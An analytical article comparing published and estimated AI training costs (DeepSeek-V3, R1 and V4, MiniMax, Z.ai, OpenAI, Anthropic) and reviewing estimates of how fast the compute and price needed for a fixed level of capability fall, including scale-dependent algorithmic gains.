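These figures count against one of the sceptics' arguments. Before DeepSeek released them, Patel and colleagues had argued that the R1 paper deliberately left out its compute because disclosure would reveal more GPUs than DeepSeek had publicly suggested. If the later table is accurate, the main R1 runs took less than twelve days on a quarter as many chips as V3 used.

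Other developers also publish costs for only the last stage of training. MiniMax reported a cost of $530,000 for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model, which took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, that stage followed further pretraining of an existing model on 7.5 trillion tokens. Adapting Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama to South-East Asian languages to create Llama-SEA-LION took about 76,000 GPU-hours, or $152,000 at $2 an hour, not counting what Meta had spent on Llama.

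### The $1.6 billion fleet

The best-known alternative to DeepSeek's figure, from Patel and colleagues, is hundreds of times larger. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. They believed the company had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and its slower variants for China. They estimated that about 10,000 of these were H100s, not the 50,000 Alexandr Wang had claimed on CNBC, and that another 10,000 were H800s. They also reported that DeepSeek had ordered many more of the weaker H20s.

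Estimates of DeepSeek's chip holdings come from outside the company, which has not published accounts that would confirm them. If the estimates are right, DeepSeek shared about 50,000 chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and the two used them for trading, serving customers and research as well as training. V3's training run used 2,048 of them, about 4%, for less than two months. Its 2.788 million GPU-hours are well under 1% of what 50,000 chips can supply in a year.

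If the fleet lasts four years and the $944 million covers the same period, the two sums together come to about $1.45 per chip per hour, whether or not the chip is in use. At that rate, V3's run would have cost $4 million. If the chips sit idle half the time, each hour of use costs twice as much, and the run would have cost $8 million. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million is between the two. The estimate that people cite to refute DeepSeek's figure is compatible with it, because the $2 hourly rental price already includes a share of what the chips cost to buy and run.

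Patel and colleagues say that quoting the $6 million as the cost of the model is like quoting one item from a product's bill of materials as the cost of the product. The comparison is fair, but the $1.6 billion is closer to the price of a factory that also makes other products. Neither sum is the cost of developing V3, which would include the experiments that led to it but exclude spending on High-Flyer's trading and on later models.

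A newcomer can rent 2,048 chips for two months for a few million dollars, but can't expect to discover V3's design in that time. DeepSeek's own fleet gave its researchers chips whenever they had an idea, and the company advertised jobs with access to tens of thousands of GPUs and no usage limits.

A fair comparison uses the same kind of figure on both sides. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and Anthropic was raising billions at the time because it also had to pay for experiments, data and staff. DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training cost should be compared with the tens of millions, because comparing it with the billions makes DeepSeek look hundreds of times more efficient than it was.

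### How much of the research bill is the final run?

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending, a figure DeepSeek has not disclosed, when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models each company released. They then compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

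| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Companies pay for a model's development before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each period's spending to models released a quarter later. They included both pretraining and post-training, and counted each base model only once, even if a company released several versions of it. They converted the estimated FLOP into dollars with the cost equation. Since nobody outside the companies knows the exact prices or utilization, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

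The results are quite uncertain. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a central estimate of $18 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a kind of lower bound, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. For reinforcement learning, the article's main text assumes 5% to 20% utilization, but its appendix assumes 1% to 10%, so it isn't clear which range produced the published shares.

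Z.ai disclosed only the fees it paid to outside computing providers. It also has some equipment of its own, so the final run's true share of its spending may be even lower than 12.3%. All of these percentages are shares of spending. The final run's share of the computation is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a big training run does.

Even with large allowances for error, final training runs accounted for less than half of R&D compute spending at all three companies. If DeepSeek spent in the same proportions, the R&D compute behind V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This is a rough guess because it applies other companies' annual shares to one model, but it is a more useful guide to what V3 cost to develop than either $5.6 million or $1.6 billion. It is also well below the hundreds of millions that Baker thought a developer needed to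 have spent on research, though Baker may have had a longer period in mind.

A follower might not have to repeat all of the leader's R&D spending. The leader has to try many research directions, often at considerable scale, to learn which ones work, and a follower can skip much of that search. If so, final training runs should make up a larger share of R&D compute for followers than for leaders.

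MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, as does Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax distilled Claude on a large scale. But Z.ai was also a follower, and its figure is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are probably too few to settle the question. MiniMax's lead over the other two depends heavily on one video model. The companies also sell different products, and their figures cover different periods.

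A further problem, which data from more companies wouldn't solve, is that the final run's share of spending doesn't show how much a developer spent in total. A follower that runs a tenth of the leader's experiments and makes its final run a tenth of the size spends 90% less, but its final-run share is the same. A proper test would compare the total R&D spending of two developers that reached the same level of capability, one first and one later. Nobody has published such a pair of figures.

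### Anthropic's spending

Anthropic's stock-market filings show much larger costs for a company at the frontier. Its compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The second quarter accounted for $5.6 billion of the 2026 figure (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

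Anthropic added its third-quarter results in Amendment No. 1 on 2 November. Spending on compute and infrastructure rose to $9.9 billion that quarter, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November, shortly before the shares began trading.

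At that rate, Anthropic spent the published cost of V3 every 75 minutes. This comparison can't be used to measure efficiency, because the $9.9 billion also pays for answering customers' requests. EconoTimes, Forlini and TMTPost all give compute spending as one sum, without separating research from serving customers, so nobody can work out from it how much Anthropic spent on developing models, or on any one model.

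The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, with revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. Epoch AI inferred from the margin that serving customers took about $2.7 billion of compute, which would put training at 60% of the two combined. The figures date from December 2025 and rest on Anthropic's own projections, which The Information described as optimistic. Applying the same split to 2026 would be a guess, since third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier and serving may well take a larger share.

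Part of the increase in 2026 also came from higher prices. The third-quarter expense includes $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. A company that rents at short notice can therefore spend significantly more on the same number of FLOP. DeepSeek's estimate assumes a price of $2 an hour, so it doesn't reflect such differences.

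The largest number in the filing is about $895.4 billion, which *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes as committed spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Some of the contracts run for as long as 20 years. Because this money is promised for future capacity, it is of little use in estimating what any existing model cost. Anthropic does seem to expect to need enormous amounts of compute, for research or for customers, whatever happens to the price of training a model as good as today's.

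### The $5.2 million rumour about DeepSeek-V4

After DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, a training cost of $5.2 million soon circulated online. FoxxeLabs' *DeepSeek V4's $5.2M Training Cost Disrupts US AI Dominance* calls the figure an estimate but doesn't say who made it. An article on the site AI Newspaper Today says V4 "reportedly" cost about the same, also without a source. The figure has no known primary source. DeepSeek gave V3's GPU-hours in the abstract of its technical report and the dollar cost in the introduction, but the abstract and introduction of *DeepSeek-V4* contain neither.

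Both articles also get the model's size wrong. FoxxeLabs gives V4 one trillion parameters, and AI Newspaper Today gives it about 37 billion active parameters. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so the reported cost may also be a distorted version of V3's, though that is speculation.

The rumoured $5.2 million cost is hard to believe for V4-Pro. Its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's. At $2 an hour, $5.2 million buys 2.6 million GPU-hours. To finish within those hours, each H800 would have to run at 105% of its 16-bit peak, or 68% of its 8-bit peak. V3's training reached 23% of the 8-bit peak, and at that speed V4-Pro's pretraining would cost nearly $16 million. Newer or cheaper chips could change the result, but checking that would require knowing which chips were used and at what price.

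A figure of $5.2 million would be reasonable for the smaller V4-Flash, but neither article is about that model. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, which would cost about $4 million at V3's speed and price.

### The figures compared

| Figure | What it counts | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3: $5.576 million | GPU time for the final training run, at an assumed $2 an hour | Earlier research, experiments, the R1-series teacher, salaries |
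| DeepSeek-R1: $294,000 | GPU time for R1-Zero, example answers and R1 | V3's base model, trials on a smaller model, salaries |
| MiniMax-M1: $530,000 | Three weeks of reinforcement learning | All pretraining, earlier research |
| DeepSeek's fleet: $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate it (Patel and colleagues) | An outside estimate for chips used in trading, research, training and serving | Salaries; any division by model or by use |
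| OpenAI: $5 billion in 2024 | Estimated R&D compute, about a tenth of it for final runs | Serving customers, salaries |
| MiniMax: $141 million; Z.ai: $216 million | R&D compute over twelve months | Serving customers, salaries; for Z.ai, its own hardware |
| Anthropic: $4.1 billion in 2025 | Reported spending on training models, which Epoch AI treats as R&D compute | Serving customers (about $2.7 billion), salaries |
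| Anthropic: $9.9 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Compute and infrastructure for research and customers together | Salaries; any division by model or by use |
| Anthropic: $895.4 billion | Commitments for future years, nearly all for compute and infrastructure | What existing models cost |
| DeepSeek-V4: $5.2 million | Unknown, as the figure has no known primary source | Unknown |

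## How fast a fixed level of capability gets cheaper to train and to use

Whether DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training cost was remarkable depends on how fast training costs were already falling. Amodei argued that it was "on trend", assuming that costs fall about fourfold a year. Other estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability range from less than threefold to about sixtyfold. At threefold, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years, while at sixtyfold it would cost about $28,000.

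Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. People use "algorithmic progress" to mean two different things, and quote figures for one as if they applied to the other. *Catch-up progress* is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of capability that some model has already reached. *Frontier progress* is the increase, due to better methods, in the capability that leading developers get from a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is probably faster, because followers can learn from the leaders' models.

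### Inferring progress from released models

Researchers estimate how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by collecting released models, with each one's date, estimated training compute and performance, and looking for later models that perform as well with less compute. The cleanest experiment would be to run an old training recipe at today's scale and measure how much compute it needs to match a current model, but nobody is likely to pay for that.

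Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given performance at predicting text about 22,000-fold, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The estimate is very uncertain, and the yearly reduction could have been anywhere from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement in performance than better methods did. The data end before reasoning models appeared, and measures of text prediction don't capture most of what post-training adds.

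Benchmark scores are closer to what people mean by capability, but a single benchmark is useful only for a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that

**score = σ(α × (C − D))**

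where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, would score 17%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, would score 93%.

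A program estimates all these values together, adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, and fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. The public index uses larger numbers. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 154, with an interval of about 152 to 158. In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian version of the statistical model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

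A model's abilities can't be fully summarised in a single number. Claude models, for example, score higher than the scale predicts on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images. But the scale does agree with outside evidence, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' *time horizons*. A time horizon, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task a model can complete, in human working time. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on the scale, and randomly dropping some of the benchmarks hardly changed that rate.

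### From capability scores to a yearly rate

To separate better methods from more compute, Ho and colleagues used a second formula:

**C = k × log F + b**

A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the quality of its methods and data. Models that share a training recipe but differ in size have the same quality of methods and data, so comparing them shows how much capability rises with compute. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, capability rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural log of compute. Among the most capable models at each date, better methods and data raised capability by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

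The estimate of 6 has a range of 1 to 50. Small errors in k change the estimate a lot because k is the divisor in an exponent. The yearly fall is about fourfold using only Llama 2, where k is 0.20, and about twentyfold using only Llama 3.1, where k is 0.12. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why k was so low for Llama 3.1. Each family has four models, so the main estimate depends heavily on twelve models from one company.

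They also tried other methods, with these results:

| Calculation | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models of each date, without distilled models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| The same, with distilled models | 5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Models with the highest b of each date | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Most capable models, with k from all models | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
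| Direct comparison of equally capable models | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

Estimating k from all models lowers the result because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the calculation attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. Including distilled models changes the result surprisingly little. This is weak evidence about how much distillation helps, because developers often don't disclose it and Ho and colleagues couldn't be sure which models to exclude.

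The direct comparison is the most literal measure of catch-up. It starts with the first model to reach a narrow band of capability, then follows each later model that reached the band with less compute than any before it. This can overstate progress if the first model used far more compute than it needed. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be 244-million-fold.

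The figure of sixtyfold a year comes from a similar calculation for models released between 2023 and 2025. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fits a separate trend at each of a dozen score thresholds. The trends differ widely, with the compute needed falling about twofold a year at a score of 50 and 30,000-fold at 45. Their weighted mean (taken on a logarithmic scale) is 57-fold, while the median is 16-fold. The median is the safer summary because a single extreme trend has little effect on it.

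Critics suspected that two models known for using a lot of compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, caused the high result. Dropping both lowers the mean only to 44-fold and leaves the median unchanged. A more serious problem is that the method always selects the lowest compute figure so far. If an outsider underestimates a model's compute, that model sets a false record, whereas most overestimates have no effect. Including models with less reliable compute estimates produces a more than ten-quadrillion-fold yearly gain at one threshold.

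Preparing models for benchmark tests could also make newer models look more efficient than they are. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing benchmarks that developers report in their announcements with benchmarks that they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could be due to chance. With k at 0.168, this difference is equivalent to a one-time gain of about a factor of two in compute, so it probably can't explain a tenfold fall every year.

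Higher running costs offset some of the saving in training. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B reasoning model beat Qwen2.5-72B, which was seven and a half months older, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it generated so many more tokens per answer that it was more expensive to run, even at a similar price per token.

The training compute needed to match a benchmark score that another model has already reached seems to fall about tenfold a year, which fits the recent evidence better than threefold. One critic of the sixtyfold figure, who thought the method overstated real progress, still forecast a 13-fold fall for the following year. A three- to sixfold fall a year is easier to defend for frontier progress. None of these calculations fully counts the compute behind teacher models and synthetic data, so total compute may not fall tenfold even if the final run's compute does.

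### What OpenAI's loss record adds

All these estimates depend on outsiders' guesses about compute, and most also depend on benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published internal measurements of the pretraining *perplexity* of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two measure the same thing. Pachocki wants developers to compare perplexity with one another and base shared safety standards on it.

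*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) analyses loss figures for 13 models released since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same text, which came from its own code and was kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in five months as it previously did in three years.

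The record plots loss against release date, without the compute that OpenAI used for each model. A lower loss could come from better methods, better data, a bigger run, or all three, so the record can't show that pretraining has become seven times more efficient.

No one can convert the fall in loss into compute without knowing OpenAI's own scaling curve. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.156 from 2.131 takes nearly 50 times the compute. The same fall from 1.955 is impossible with any amount of compute, because that loss is only 0.138 above the formula's minimum. The formula describes different models and different text, so neither result applies to OpenAI, but they show that the conversion depends heavily on how far the starting loss is above the curve's minimum.

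The break may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. A LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing capacity that had been growing in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but it fits the timing. If it did happen, the later slope would be a poor guide to the long-run rate.

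*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives Anthropic's own loss curve, emphasises that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The compute needed for a given capability can therefore change a lot while loss hardly changes.

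According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) did not. In a lightly reviewed note, METR researchers hypothesized that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This finding deserves some caution, because when Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data that contained none, it still detected one 38% of the time.

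### The price of reaching a fixed score

Prices are easier to observe than training compute because companies publish them. Early comparisons used the price per token. Using this measure, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching various benchmark scores had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

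Price per token is a poor measure of cost when models use very different numbers of tokens. In one case Epoch AI describes, a later model matched an earlier model's score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, using 5 million tokens instead of 43 million. The cost fell only about threefold in eight months, so the price per token must have risen.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues calculated the price of running a whole benchmark by multiplying archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). They estimated that the price for models with the same score fell five- to tenfold a year, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance.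 The evidence is strongest for GPQA Diamond, with 138 prices from 93 models, and weakest for SWE-bench Verified, with 21 prices from 19 models.

To estimate how much of the fall in price came from algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found that prices still fell about threefold a year. That figure includes the effects of distillation, better data and mixture-of-experts designs. It may also include some hardware progress, since chips can improve faster at running models than their peak speed suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

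*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found a faster fall of 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. The study tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. A summary for Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. This cost $0.30 a question with a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, about 725 times less.

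The price fell much faster in that example than on average. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. It fell fastest when a level of performance was new, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors arrive. If so, some of the early fall reflects shrinking profit, not technical progress. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

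Most customers don't switch to the cheapest adequate model every month. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or only about twofold. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Zhu also removed benchmarks suspected of *contamination*, meaning their questions may have been in the training data. This hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original estimate. Any price trend based on benchmarks could be just as sensitive to which benchmarks are included.

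| Study | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Posted prices, adjusted for quality | About 2-fold |

### Cheap answers from expensive models

None of these prices measures what it cost to develop the models. A developer pays for development once and for inference with every answer, so with enough customers, even a very large development cost can add very little to the price of each answer.

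Suppose that serving a million tokens costs $1.00 and the developer charges $1.05. If the model cost $100 million to develop, the developer recovers that cost after selling 2 quadrillion tokens. If it cost $1 billion, the developer has to sell 20 quadrillion at the same price. A customer who sees only the price can't tell how much the model cost to develop.

The price of using a model may not cover any of the cost of developing it, for example when a company hosts someone else's open-weight model or sells below cost. When a developer spends more on training to make answers cheaper, as Meta did with its small Llama 3, the low price partly results from the high training cost. GPT-5.6 Luna is priced at $0.0004 an answer, but the company behind it was already spending billions of dollars a year on R&D compute in 2024.

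Using AI gets cheaper only for a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the newest frontier models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending on inference.

### Falling and rising costs at the same time

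The cost of training frontier models is also rising, even as a fixed level of capability gets cheaper to train. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year and training cost 3.5-fold. Total compute spending, which includes the cost of serving customers, is growing at a similar pace, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI by Epoch AI's calculations. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

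Suppose a developer reaches a new level of capability with a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. On H100 chips at 35% utilization and $2 an hour, the run costs about $16 million. The table compares the cost of a new frontier run with the cost of repeating the original result later, if the compute needed to repeat it falls threefold or tenfold a year. If the compute used in frontier runs grows fivefold a year while their cost grows 3.5-fold, the cost per FLOP must fall by a factor of about 1.43 a year. The same decline is applied to the repeat runs in the table.

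| Years later | Same capability, 3-fold gains | Same capability, 10-fold gains | New frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP, $16 million | 10²⁵ FLOP, $16 million | 10²⁵ FLOP, $16 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $3.7 million | 10²⁴ FLOP, $1.1 million | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $56 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $870,000 | 10²³ FLOP, $78,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $196 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, $200,000 | 10²² FLOP, $5,500 | 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, $686 million |

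After three years, the old capability costs between $5,500 and $200,000 to train, while the leader is paying $686 million for a new one. The $5,500 is probably too low, since few of the comparisons behind the tenfold figure follow one level of capability for three years. Inference prices fall more slowly as a level of performance ages, and the compute needed to train to that level may too. All these amounts cover only the final training run.

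A developer that keeps its budget at $16 million can train a better model every year, but it falls further behind a leader that keeps raising its spending. With threefold gains, it matches the leader's $56 million model about 10 months after the leader trained it, but needs about 31 months to match the $686 million model. With tenfold gains, the delays are about 6 and 17 months. To keep the delay constant, the follower would have to raise its spending as fast as the leader. These estimates assume that a $16 million run benefits as much from each improvement as a $686 million run, which may not be true.

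## Whether efficiency gains reach developers with little compute

A developer that spends $16 million on a training run would need about 31 months to match a $686 million model if the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year and the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.43 a year. This estimate assumes that new methods help both developers equally, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They found that the most important improvements saved far more compute in large runs than in small ones, and conclude that developers with large budgets have gained the most.

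### How a gain can grow with compute

Let f(C) be the compute-equivalent gain of a new method over an old one that uses C FLOP. Whether f(C) changes with scale depends on how quickly each method's loss falls as compute grows.

In the invented example below, the two methods do equally well in a small run. The old method needs a hundred times more compute to halve the loss above the floor (the part that a better model could remove), while the new one needs only ten times more.

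| Loss above the floor | Old method (FLOP) | New method (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| 2 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 10 |
| 1 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10²² | 10¹⁹ | 1,000 |

Both methods follow power laws in compute, C. The loss above the floor is proportional to C^−a for the old method and C^−b for the new one, with a = 0.15 and b = 0.30. The gain is proportional to C^(1 − a/b). If a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain keeps growing with compute, even if nobody improves either method. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would see no benefit from the new method and might well abandon it.

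### Many small changes and one large one

Gundlach and colleagues first measured improvements one at a time in a 3.6-million-parameter *Transformer*, the design behind almost all current language models. They swapped single components for older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A better optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters, gave 1.67-fold, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold. Different learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

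Together, these gains are smaller than their product. Multiplying them, along with the gain from the Transformer design, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over an *LSTM*, the leading earlier design, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The measured improvement was 7.9-fold. One possible reason is that components suit the models they were designed for, so putting one old part into a modern model does more harm than it would in an old model. The size of the shortfall also depends on how the gains are measured. For four of the newer components, the product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the combined gain was 1.33-fold when measured from curves fitted across model sizes and 2.7-fold when measured from individual training runs.

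The next experiment compared how the designs scale, using Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. The fitted scaling exponents were 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, suggests the LSTM would need about 77 times as much. A Transformer with four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. The newer components therefore give about the same gain at every scale tested, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

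With those exponents, f(C) grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. For a developer that has already switched to Transformers, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

The second change whose benefit grows with scale is the move to compute-optimal allocation. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its effect from the published scaling laws, assuming that developers really had followed the earlier rule and then the later one. Combining everything at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 model, gives this reconstruction:

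| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Compute-optimal allocation | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes treated as equally useful at every scale, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, their shares are measured on a log scale, where a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold one. Measured this way, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

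### Progress compared with what?

When an efficiency gain depends on scale, the yearly rate of progress depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year because the gap widens as the runs get bigger. Efficiency relative to dense Transformers doesn't rise at all if mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain, as Gundlach and colleagues assume. Anyone who extrapolates the 63% is therefore forecasting progress relative to LSTMs, which hardly anyone still uses.

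A developer whose compute isn't growing should therefore expect slower efficiency gains than the published rates. Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubles about every 7 months when compute grows at its historical rate, and about every 13 months when compute is fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the progress at fixed compute comes from a single change, the switch to Transformers.

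The reconstruction falls 6.5-fold short of the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, inferred from released models. Better data could explain some of the difference, but the 22,000-fold estimate may also be too high. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose the size of a run after seeing how good their methods are. If developers with better methods make bigger runs, a statistical model attributes the methods' gains to the extra data and understates progress. The model overstates progress if good methods instead lead developers to make smaller runs.

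Whitfill can't say which effect is stronger, but gives one reason to think the 2024 study overstated the rate of progress. The study found an exponent for training data of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. The rate is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so the study's figure may be about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the full correction looks too large. Dividing the overall growth rate by nine would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain even in tiny models.

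### How small is "small"?

The claim that large developers gained most depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer tested needed roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 figure is for about 65,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a reply to an earlier version of the study, calls such an extrapolation heroic, though it accepts that scale-dependence probably matters. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while holding fixed the result measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, their estimate of the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

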